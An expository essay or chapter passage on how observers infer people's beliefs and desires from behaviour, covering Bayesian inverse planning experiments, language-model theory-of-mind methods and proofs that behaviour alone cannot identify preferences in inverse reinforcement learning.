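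This is a version of Stich's soft line, because it models people as roughly rational and more likely to make minor mistakes than serious ones.

### From actions back to beliefs and desires

Bayes' rule runs the formula backwards:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

The left side is what the observer wants to know: the probability that the person has belief b and desire d, given that they did a. The last term, the *prior*, is how probable that combination seemed before the person did anything. The middle term comes from the first formula. The observer therefore considers a belief and desire more probable than before if they would have made the action likely, and less probable if they would have made it unlikely.

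These terms correspond to Dennett's five steps. An observer who uses the first formula treats the person as a rational agent, which is step 1. The prior covers steps 2 and 3, because the observer can use it to favour the beliefs and desires that someone in that position ought to have. Calculating V for each action is step 4, and P(a | b, d) is the prediction of step 5, expressed as a probability. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to revise the ascribed beliefs and desires based on what the person did.

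The calculation also shows the limit of what an observer can learn by watching Dennett's man under the tree. Wanting to stay dry and wanting to get soaked, each paired with a suitable belief about trees, make standing there equally sensible, so the probability of his standing there is the same under both. If the observer starts out thinking the wish to get soaked is a thousand times less likely, it will still be a thousand times less likely after a hundred rainy days. Dennett's assumption of good design enters the calculation as a number in the prior, which the observer can't learn by watching the man.

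### The student who turned back

A student is standing beside a Korean food truck. A second truck, which may be Mexican or Lebanese, is hidden behind a building. He walks round the building, sees that the second truck is Lebanese, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

Suppose that his favourite food could be Mexican, Lebanese or Korean, and that his favourite is worth 10 points to him. If it is Mexican or Lebanese, Korean is worth 5 and the remaining food nothing. If it is Korean, the other two are worth nothing. He loses 1 point for walking round the building and another for walking back. Suppose also that he is either 80 per cent sure of finding the Mexican truck or 80 per cent sure of finding the Lebanese one. The three possible desires and two possible beliefs make six combinations. We give each the same prior and set β at 1.

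If he loves Mexican food and expects to find it, going round is worth 9 points when he is right. When he is wrong, he comes back for Korean and gets 5 minus 2, or 3. The average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, compared with 5 for eating Korean food straight away, so the formula gives him a 94 per cent chance of going. The same sums for the other combinations give:

| Favourite | Expects to find | Chance of going round | Chance of then turning back | Probability after both |
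|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 94% | 98% | 63% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 31% | 98% | 21% |
| Korean | Mexican | 12% | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 12% | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 94% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 31% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

When he walks past the Korean truck, the probability that Korean is his favourite falls from 33 per cent to 9 per cent, and the probabilities for Mexican and Lebanese rise to 46 per cent each. The observer still can't tell which truck he expects, because he would be equally likely to walk on if he loved Mexican food and expected the Mexican truck or loved Lebanese food and expected the Lebanese truck. When he turns back, the odds that his favourite is Mexican rather than Lebanese rise from even to about 400 to 1. The probability that he had expected the Mexican truck rises from 50 per cent to 71 per cent.

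He turned back after seeing the Lebanese truck, so the turn was only indirect evidence of what he had expected. The observer could infer from it that he probably wanted Mexican food, and someone who wants Mexican food is much more likely to walk round the building if he expects to find it there.

An observer who assumes that the student knew what was behind the building does much worse. Walking round to a truck he didn't want is then a pointless detour, whichever of the other two foods he likes best. The calculation gives Korean a 50 per cent chance of being his favourite and Mexican 49, although no Mexican truck came to the campus. The program in the kitchen made the same mistake when it assumed that the woman knew the fridge was empty as she walked to it.

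### Testing the calculation against people

The student comes from an experiment by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Sixteen people watched short animations of a triangle, representing the student, moving around a simple map. The buildings, trucks, starting point and route varied. The participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the outset that the hidden parking space held a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. When the student turned back as described above, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected a Mexican truck in the hidden space.

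The model for these judgements was a longer version of the calculation above. It computed what the student could see from each point, updated his beliefs accordingly, and calculated the value of his possible routes. Baker and colleagues compared the model's output with people's average ratings for 73 animations, after excluding five others in which the student's route made no sense for a rational agent. They also tested three simpler models.

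In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's route and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that either the Afghani or the Burmese cart might be closed. In one case he looks north, goes to look west, then returns to the north and eats there. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. Presumably he found the Afghani cart closed, since he would have tried the east if it hadn't been in the west.

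The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Treats walking as free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

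The model without false beliefs was also worse at matching people's judgements of desire, as we would expect from the worked example. The model based on movement matched their judgements of belief about as well as the full model, but it needed ten separately fitted weights, and 48 for the carts.

The result for desires is less impressive than the number of animations (73) suggests, because they fall into seven types, such as "goes round, then turns back", and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). The experiment tested judgements of belief more thoroughly, because these varied with small changes in the map. The model predicted some of that variation.

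### Effort as evidence

People evidently take effort into account when they judge what someone wants. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that people do so from early childhood. On their account, we expect others to choose whatever gives the largest reward after subtracting the cost. An observer usually knows neither number and uses Bayes' rule to infer both:

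P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

C stands for how burdensome the person finds different actions, and R for how rewarding they find different outcomes. As with the slopes that the ten-month-olds watched, the effort someone makes for a goal sets a lower limit on how much they value it, and the effort they refuse to make sets an upper limit. So we learn more about how much the woman wants milk if she walks to the shop through snow than if she walks to the fridge. We learn more from a refusal when the action is easy. Someone who won't reach for a glass at her elbow can't want it much, but someone who won't go out in the snow for milk may still want it quite badly.

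In one of their experiments, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, then chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had picked each snack once, but five-year-olds said it preferred crackers. In another, the crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one. One puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both the same, and both took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that liked crackers better, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

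Even two-year-olds consider how hard an action is for someone when they judge character. In one study, they watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first attempt and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but they judged the less competent one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

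Costs and rewards aren't always easy to separate. A man who climbs a hill may put up with the climb for the view, or he may enjoy climbing and not care about the view. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suppose that people start by treating actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that one fails. A robot that started the same way would offer a man who enjoys climbing a lift to the top, and he would miss the part he wanted.

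### What a single choice reveals

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied choices alone, without movement or false beliefs. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. For about half the students, the options were bags of sweets. These students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X.

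Suppose that each kind of sweet is worth either 1 or 2 points to someone, with a 40 per cent chance of 2. If she picks a bag holding only X over a bag holding only A, the chance that X is worth 2 to her rises to 51 per cent. If she also turns down a bag holding only B, it rises to 56 per cent. If her bag holds both X and A and the alternative is B, it rises only to 45 per cent, because she may have wanted A or just more sweets. If every bag contains X, it stays at 40 per cent.

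The model's rankings closely matched the students', with a correlation of 0.98. Jern and colleagues then showed that both halves of Bayes' rule were necessary. The sign ∝ leaves out a division by P(a), the probability of the action averaged over everything the person might want. A model without this division, based only on how likely the choice would be from someone who liked X best, gave rankings that correlated negatively with the students' (−0.51). It treated taking four sweets over one as strong evidence of a preference for X, though nearly anybody would make that choice. A model based only on how surprising the choice was had a correlation of 0.74.

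The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. The model did slightly worse here, at 0.90. Jern and colleagues also found that, for 21 out of 39 people, a single simple feature of the choices (such as how many options the chooser had turned down) predicted their rankings at least as well as the model did. The calculation therefore describes the group's average judgement of unpleasant choices better than it describes how most individuals reached theirs. In a further experiment, people did not expect others always to choose the best option, which supports including something like β in the formula.

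### People who plan badly

The number β represents every mistake as a slip at the moment of acting. But people also make mistakes by following a plan that doesn't look far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze game in which a player wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way, then can't open the next one. A careful player would have collected two other keys first. An onlooker can still see that the player wanted the blue gem, but a program designed to model players as competent planners who occasionally slip can't easily explain these moves as an attempt to get it.

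Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the competent planner with one that looks ahead a limited, random number of steps, heads for the most promising place it has found, and plans again when it gets there. The program that observes the player keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and replaces those that have become very unlikely.

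Eight people judged a player's goal at intervals along ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes good planning with random slips. The older method did worse even though it had advance information about which positions the player would visit.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests in which the players' goals were known, so they could check whether the program was right. Three-quarters of the way through the maze, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time. Without its advance knowledge, the older method did so 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among the three gems. It also took 55 minutes to prepare, because it had to work out what to do from a vast number of positions for every goal, while the new program took about three seconds.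 But in a taxi game with only 125 possible positions, the older method was right 92 per cent of the time at the same stage, compared with 67 per cent for the new program. When five people played the maze, the new program identified 79 per cent of their goals.

This model covers one kind of mistake. It might fit the astronaut who forgot to allow for the asteroid, since he didn't consider enough before acting, but it doesn't fit the boy at the lemonade stand, who got his subtraction wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman have modeled other departures from good planning, including false beliefs and inconsistency over time, but someone still has to decide beforehand which mistakes each model will include.

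### Letting a language model propose the candidates

Inverse planning also requires someone to list the possible beliefs and desires. In the food-truck experiment, researchers wrote this list by hand, and it could not be used to judge a player in a maze. Since 2024, several groups have instead used large language models, which can take a description of a situation and suggest what a person in it might think or want.

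In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *AutoToM* (2025), a language model reads a story and picks out what happened and what each person did. It then suggests a few beliefs and goals the person might have, and estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. The program combines these estimates and, if the answer is still too uncertain, adds another unknown, such as the person's goal, or goes back to an earlier event.

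One of its test stories concerns Kavya, a florist who sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them for a customer. At first the program includes only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and it gives a 50 per cent probability that she thinks they are fresh. It then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging roses that she knows are damaged.

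Across five sets of such questions, AutoToM was right 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, the language model it relied on, scored 63 per cent when it answered the questions directly. A version in which people specified the unknowns scored 83 per cent, so choosing them automatically lost little accuracy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these figures don't show whether a much stronger model would gain as much from the added calculation. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes suggests irrelevant candidates, misjudges probabilities when candidates are similar, or leaves out an unknown that matters. It also stops once it is confident enough, so with the wrong candidates it can settle on a wrong answer.

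In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead had the language model write a small program describing the situation, the available actions and what the person might want or believe. A separate inverse-planning program then did all the calculations. They tested this method on the original food-truck animations and on mazes with new rules, such as keys that open only doors of a different colour. It matched people's judgements more closely than the language models they compared it with, including OpenAI's o3, a larger model designed for reasoning. The match was significantly worse when they kept the descriptions but had the language model guess the answers, so the explicit calculation helped.

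There is other evidence that GPT-4o's judgements don't fit together as Bayes' rule requires. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the model's predictions of what people would do, given their beliefs and desires, with the beliefs and desires it inferred from what people did. A more lenient test required only that the model predict an action when given the belief or desire it had inferred from that action. The paper concludes that GPT-4o lacks core features of theory of mind.

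*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) also applies the method to a robot that builds something with a person, each viewing it from a different side. The robot isn't given the design for the person's side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible design, and the robot favours the designs whose predictions match the pieces the person has added or removed. This avoids calculating the best plan for every design, but the result depends on how well the language model predicts people.

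A language model that has read the whole story can also use information Kavya lacks, such as what it has read about the monkey, when it ascribes beliefs to her. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that these methods don't usually specify which evidence the person had access to and which part of the calculation it may affect. Dennett's original rule for beliefs includes this restriction, since it ascribes only the truths that someone's own experience has made available.

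### How far to trust the answers

Inverse planning can choose only among the explanations on its list. Suppose the student liked Korean food best and walked round the building to stretch his legs. None of the six combinations in the worked example includes a liking for walks, and their probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so the calculation still gives Mexican food 84 per cent. A language model might have suggested the walk, but it isn't guaranteed to suggest the right explanation every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which used between three and twenty possible goals, whereas people can have any number.

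Longer lists take more computation. Ten food trucks can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways, before counting the student's possible beliefs about where each one is. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. Most tests have used small maps, mazes and short stories. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) similarly criticizes recent work on groups of language models that track one another's beliefs and goals for being confined to "game-like or synthetic settings".

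These tests also tend to use a flat prior, so every belief and desire on the list starts out equally likely. That is reasonable for an invented student, but someone observing a real one would want to know whether he is a vegetarian, or whether the Mexican truck ever comes on Tuesdays. Dennett's second and third steps rely on this kind of knowledge, and the experiments mostly leave it out.

Most of the correlations reported here measure agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong. The student in the animations was a triangle with no real food preferences, so nobody could check whether the sixteen people had judged him correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could check their program's answers because they knew the players' goals, but it is much harder to know what somebody wants out of life.

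Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish between models of how people decide and models of how people think others decide. The formula with β does well as a model of how people think others decide. It has a long-standing problem as a model of how people actually decide, because decades of experiments have shown that people break the rules of rational decision-making in systematic ways, not just through random slips. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues likewise offer their calculus as a theory of how people understand one another, and don't claim that people act that way.

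A program that matches people's judgements about someone walking to lunch may also be right about what he wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when they move around to get food, so others read them correctly, but that we may still assume rationality in situations where people plan badly. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of someone who fails to help when helping would have been easy. We tend to conclude that he doesn't care, though he may have meant to help and planned it badly. A program that matched our judgements perfectly would reach the same conclusion.

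## Why behaviour alone does not show what someone wants

Suppose an observer knows exactly what a woman would do in any situation, including ones that have never come up. They still can't work out from this alone what she wants, for two reasons. First, different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. For example, a woman who expects rain and slightly dislikes getting wet may behave just like one who doubts that it will rain and hates getting wet. Second, different combinations of desires and ways of reasoning can also produce the same behaviour. Someone who gets what she wants behaves just like someone who wanted the opposite but always chose the worst way to get it.

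### Beliefs trade off against desires

A woman leaving the house has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose having it gains her 2 points if it rains, and carrying it loses her 1 point if it stays dry. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. On average, taking the umbrella gains her 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so she takes it.

Suppose instead that she puts the chance of rain at only 20 per cent, but hates getting wet and minds carrying the umbrella a little less. She gains 4 points by having it in the rain and loses 0.75 points by carrying it in the dry. On average, taking it gains her 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2 points. The gain is the same as before, so she makes the same choice. If she sometimes slips, the formula with β also gives the same chance that she takes the umbrella, 55 per cent when β is 1.

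The two accounts agree because of how we calculate the value of an action:

V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is a way the world might turn out, such as rain. P(s) is how probable the person thinks s is, and U(a, s) is how many points action a would bring her if s happened. Σ means that we add up the results for every s. Because each probability is multiplied by a number of points, we can halve the probability of rain and double all the points that depend on rain without changing their product. In the umbrella case, the probability of dry weather then rises from 60 to 80 per cent, so we also have to cut the dry-weather points to three-quarters of what they were to keep the value of every action the same. Someone who sees only her choices can at best learn the products, which can be divided into beliefs and desires in infinitely many ways.

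We can use bets on rain to measure her beliefs separately from her desires only if we assume that she values a pound equally in all weathers. Suppose a friend promises her a pound if it rains, and a pound is normally worth 1 point to her. If she thinks rain is 40 per cent likely, the promise is worth 0.4 points. If she thinks it is 20 per cent likely but values a pound twice as much on a wet day, the promise is worth 0.2 × 2, which is also 0.4. Assuming that she values a pound equally in all weathers is sensible for most people, but it is an assumption about what she wants, and more bets can't test it.

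New evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose she knows that a dark cloud appears on 90 per cent of wet mornings and 30 per cent of dry ones. She looks out of the window and updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

| | Began at 40% | Began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain after a dark cloud | 67% | 43% |
| Average gain from taking the umbrella | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Chance of rain after a clear sky | 9% | 3% |
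| Average gain from taking the umbrella | −0.74 | −0.59 |

On both accounts, she takes the umbrella if she sees a cloud and leaves it if she doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of rain by a factor that is the same on both accounts, and multiplies the probability of dry weather by another factor that is also the same on both. It then divides by a total that differs between the accounts, but this scales the values of taking and leaving the umbrella equally, so it can't change which is better.

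It does change the size of the gain. If her β is 1, she takes the umbrella on 73 per cent of cloudy mornings on the first account and 78 per cent on the second. An observer who knew that her β was exactly 1 and never varied could therefore tell the accounts apart by counting her slips. But that requires knowing how she makes mistakes, which the observer can't learn from her behaviour alone either.

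The difference matters when a helper knows something that she doesn't. Suppose a good forecast puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. On the first account, taking the umbrella now loses her 0.1 points on average, so the helper should tell her to leave it at home. On the second, it gains her 0.675 points, so the helper should hand it to her. Dennett's rule of ascribing true beliefs would help. If it rains on 40 per cent of mornings like this one, and she has lived in the town for years, she probably believes the chance of rain is close to 40 per cent. That is a good guess, but it could still be wrong, as was the guess that the woman in the kitchen knew what was in her fridge.

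In the umbrella case, the two accounts at least agree that she would rather stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, whose behaviour fits two opposite desires, to win the hand or to lose it. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may be going by the odds because she wants the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

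We could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she has already seen Bob's cards, because we would then know what she believes. Reading the procedure she follows would also help, if we could do it. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the procedure helps only if its labels mean what they seem to mean, and that someone looking into a brain would first have to find out what each part represents.

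McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, deal with the problem by not separating beliefs from desires. They describe an agent by a single state that combines an imagined environment, which needn't resemble the real one, with a signal that marks success. An observer may ascribe this state to a system if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

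McGregor and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot that has to get some milk delivered and doesn't know whether its first order went through, though there is a 90 per cent chance that it did. Button A brings milk only if the first order went through, and button B only if it didn't. One delivery is enough, so the robot should press B. We can describe the robot as 90 per cent sure the milk is coming and having no use for more, or as certain the order failed and still wanting milk. McGregor and colleagues' rule for updating the combined state, "value-laden filtering", produces the second description, in which the robot updates as though it had not yet succeeded, whether or not it has. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works, but only if we rewrite the goal so that a second success doesn't count.

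On this approach, every system has at least one permissible description, and usually many. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that for any system that doesn't act at random, one can imagine an environment where its behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, the environment could make success impossible as soon as the system does anything else. Dennett's lectern could be described this way too. McGregor and colleagues accept that such a description is not very informative, and that they cannot yet say which descriptions are better.

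### Desires trade off against reasoning

Even if we knew everything a person believes, we would still have to know how they get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process the planner. The planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and it includes all of the person's good sense, bad habits and mistakes. We observe only π, and have to work out both p and R.

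Any reward function is compatible with any policy, and the proof takes one line. Whatever a person does, there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function we give it, so we can pair it with any reward function and still match what the person does.

Stich's example of Smith, who gets painful hives for a week if he eats chocolate, shows how odd the alternatives can be. Suppose he always leaves chocolate off his shopping list at home, then always buys a bar when he sees one at the checkout. In both places he can choose chocolate or no chocolate. Each row of the table gives a planner and a reward function that together produce exactly this behaviour.

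| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher score, but grabs any chocolate within reach | No chocolate 1, chocolate 0 | Take him to a till without sweets |
| Does what Smith does, whatever the scores | Everything 0 | Nothing, since nothing matters to him |
| Always picks the highest score | 1 for leaving it off the list and for buying it at the till, otherwise 0 | Keep it off the list and hand him a bar at the till |
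| Always picks the lowest score | −1 for leaving it off the list and for buying it at the till, otherwise 0 | Add it to the list and stop him buying it at the till |
| Picks the lower score, but grabs any chocolate within reach | No chocolate −1, chocolate 0 | Give him chocolate whenever possible |

The top row is what most people would say about Smith. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three "degenerate", because either the planner or the reward function is just a copy of his behaviour. The bottom row reverses the sign of the scores in the top row and has the planner pursue low scores instead of high ones, so the two changes cancel out. All five rows predict every purchase Smith will ever make, but a helper who trusted the bottom one would keep giving him hives.

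A cautious helper can limit the damage, though not by much. Everitt and colleagues proved in a similar setting that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose chocolate and no chocolate can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Smith. A helper who always withholds chocolate may leave him 2 points worse off than he could have been. One who tosses a coin leaves him at most 1 point worse off on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

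Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they do less harm. If we double all of Smith's scores or add 5 to each, the same actions remain best. Some reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but not in another, so an observer can tell them apart by watching the person in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help identify Smith's planner, because his policy already covers every shop he could walk into, and all five rows give the same actions in each one.

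The policy also covers what he would do under pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the product, and infers that they really like it. This inference depends on people being as rational after the advertisement as before. The same purchases are also consistent with a different planner, in which the advertisement overrode what people wanted.

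### Why simpler explanations don't win

Scientists always have more than one explanation for their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the rows with reversed scores, even though those rows look contrived. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

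If we have a program for a planner and a reward function, we can get the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs little more than the policy. For example, "Does what Smith does, and everything scores 0" is a program for Smith's behaviour with a few extra words. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so the bottom row of the table is about as simple as the top one.

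Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results assuming the programs are written in a "reasonable" language, one in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Smith is the single character "0" and every other account runs to thousands of pages. No one would choose to program in such a language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that rules it out.

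They also conjecture that the sensible account is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, which they argue for but do not prove. A full account of someone's biases has to contain a great many details. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must include the strength of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In some well-known experiments, they gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the sensible account depends on judgements like these, it must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have been looking for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years, and none has won general agreement.

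*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so behaviour can't be enough to work them out. A reader objected that behaviour also contains a great deal of information, most of it irrelevant to what anyone wants. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any account with biases in it. This shorter argument assumes what the paper left as a conjecture.

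It matters whether the conjecture is true. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter program about 1,000 times more probable. The proofs show only that the degenerate accounts are within some fixed number of bits of the simplest one, so the sensible account could still be the simplest by ten bits, and therefore much more probable than the others. If the conjecture is right, the sensible account is far less probable than the degenerate ones. Either way, simplicity can't reliably separate the sensible account from its reversal, because which of them is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language.

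Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Preferring a simple reward function leads to one that scores everything 0, and preferring a simple planner leads to one that always picks the option with the highest score.

### Predicting people and satisfying them

Armstrong argued that it is easy to reject any particular wrong account of what people want by pointing to an obvious fact, but that a vast number of wrong accounts remain, many of them simpler than the right one. This was a reply to a reader of an earlier version of the argument, which Armstrong had posted online. The reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have inflicted a stab wound. To the reader, that seemed a good enough reason to reject any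 account on which people want the opposite of what they do. The reader thought a large collection of such cases might still rule out the rest, but Armstrong wanted to see the rules written out first.

In the sandwich case, the evidence counts against the reversed account only if we already assume that people don't want to be stabbed. Nearly everyone would grant this, but observed behaviour alone can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative* assumption, one about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. They add that people must share many such assumptions, since people constantly judge one another's wants and errors and often agree.

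A commenter called Veedrac objected that Armstrong hadn't shown that simplicity can't distinguish a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Even if simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward function from their reversal when both are just formulas, the same may not be true of real people, who are physical things.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answered that when we say someone has certain preferences, we are adopting an interpretation for a purpose, not stating a fact about the world. We take Dennett's intentional stance to predict what someone will do, and what Armstrong calls the preference stance to find out what to satisfy or maximise on their behalf. The two are easy to confuse because both divide a person into what they want and how well they pursue it, but a division that is excellent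 for predicting what someone will do can be useless for helping them. All five accounts of Smith are equally good for prediction.

Predicting people and working out what they want feel like one task because we use the same abilities for both. Armstrong suggests that our own goals evolved together with our sense of how people with goals behave. When we use empathy to work out what Smith wants, we also get better at predicting him. This makes the sensible account of what he wants easy for us, even though it isn't simple in itself. Similarly, humans find "Thor is angry" an easy explanation of thunder, though it is far more complex than electromagnetism for anything without a human mind to draw on. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still believe they are fully rational, and that this belief "would not be wrong."

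This answers Veedrac only in part. Suppose the shortest program for Smith's behaviour stores a dislike of hives, looks for ways to avoid them, and gives in when chocolate is close. The degenerate accounts would then be short only because they contain this program, and someone who read it might find the sensible account inside. Comparing the lengths of the finished accounts would never reveal this. The theorem does not rule out this possibility, but people may not work this way, and even if they do, the parts may not be recognisable.

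Dennett, who thought belief was objective, would probably have resisted the claim that preferences aren't facts about the world. Ella's two interpreters agreed about most of her life, but the reversed account of Smith differs from the sensible one on everything he wants. Dennett's procedure never produces the reversed account because it starts by treating the person as rational, which fixes the planner before anyone looks at the behaviour. That works as long as people are nearly rational. To account for Smith or the boy at the lemonade stand, we have to relax the assumption of rationality, and then behaviour no longer determines what they want.

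### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, programs that learn rewards usually assume a planner that either chooses the best action or slips at random at a rate set by β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete account of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Every assumed planner will therefore be wrong to some extent, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the program's estimate of what people want.

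Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, while the formula with β tolerates some. If a program using the formula only has to learn which actions are best, it will succeed with anyone who, in each situation, sometimes tries every action but chooses the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If it also has to rank all the worse policies correctly, it can safely be wrong only about the value of β. Smith does not meet even the easier condition, because he makes the worse choice every time at the checkout.

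In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors can be. On their scale, two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 apart if they are unrelated. If the program is even slightly wrong about how much less people care about later rewards than about immediate ones, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

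In a made-up case, a man values tomorrow's points at 90 per cent of today's. He turns down a treatment that would do nothing for him, because staying at home is worth 1 point. A program that wrongly uses 89 per cent can still account for his refusal by scoring the treatment as a loss of 178 points today and a gain of 200 tomorrow. The treatment's total is then 0.89 × 200 − 178 = 0, which is less than 1. If someone later corrects the figure to 90 per cent but keeps the scores, the total becomes 180 − 178 = 2, and the program books him in for the treatment.

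The program can go just as wrong if it misunderstands how actions work. Suppose someone is crossing a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. They might get 1 point for each outcome, or they might lose 1 point for going straight right and get 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. They would behave the same on the slippery floor either way. On a floor with good grip, they would step right in the first case and avoid doing so in the second.

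These are worst cases. The treatment example needs two enormous scores that almost cancel out, and few people would take such an explanation seriously. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the assumed planner can lead to a huge error in the reward, but their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the program observes, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They then prove that under certain conditions the average squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the planner. Roughly, the main condition is that making something more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. For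 example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. In their tests, small planner errors did not lead to huge reward errors for most of the ordinary biases they tried, but they also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated players who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, and then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to work out where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were skilled pilots would get the pad's location wrong. As the researchers made the assumed player more realistic, the program's error fell steadily.

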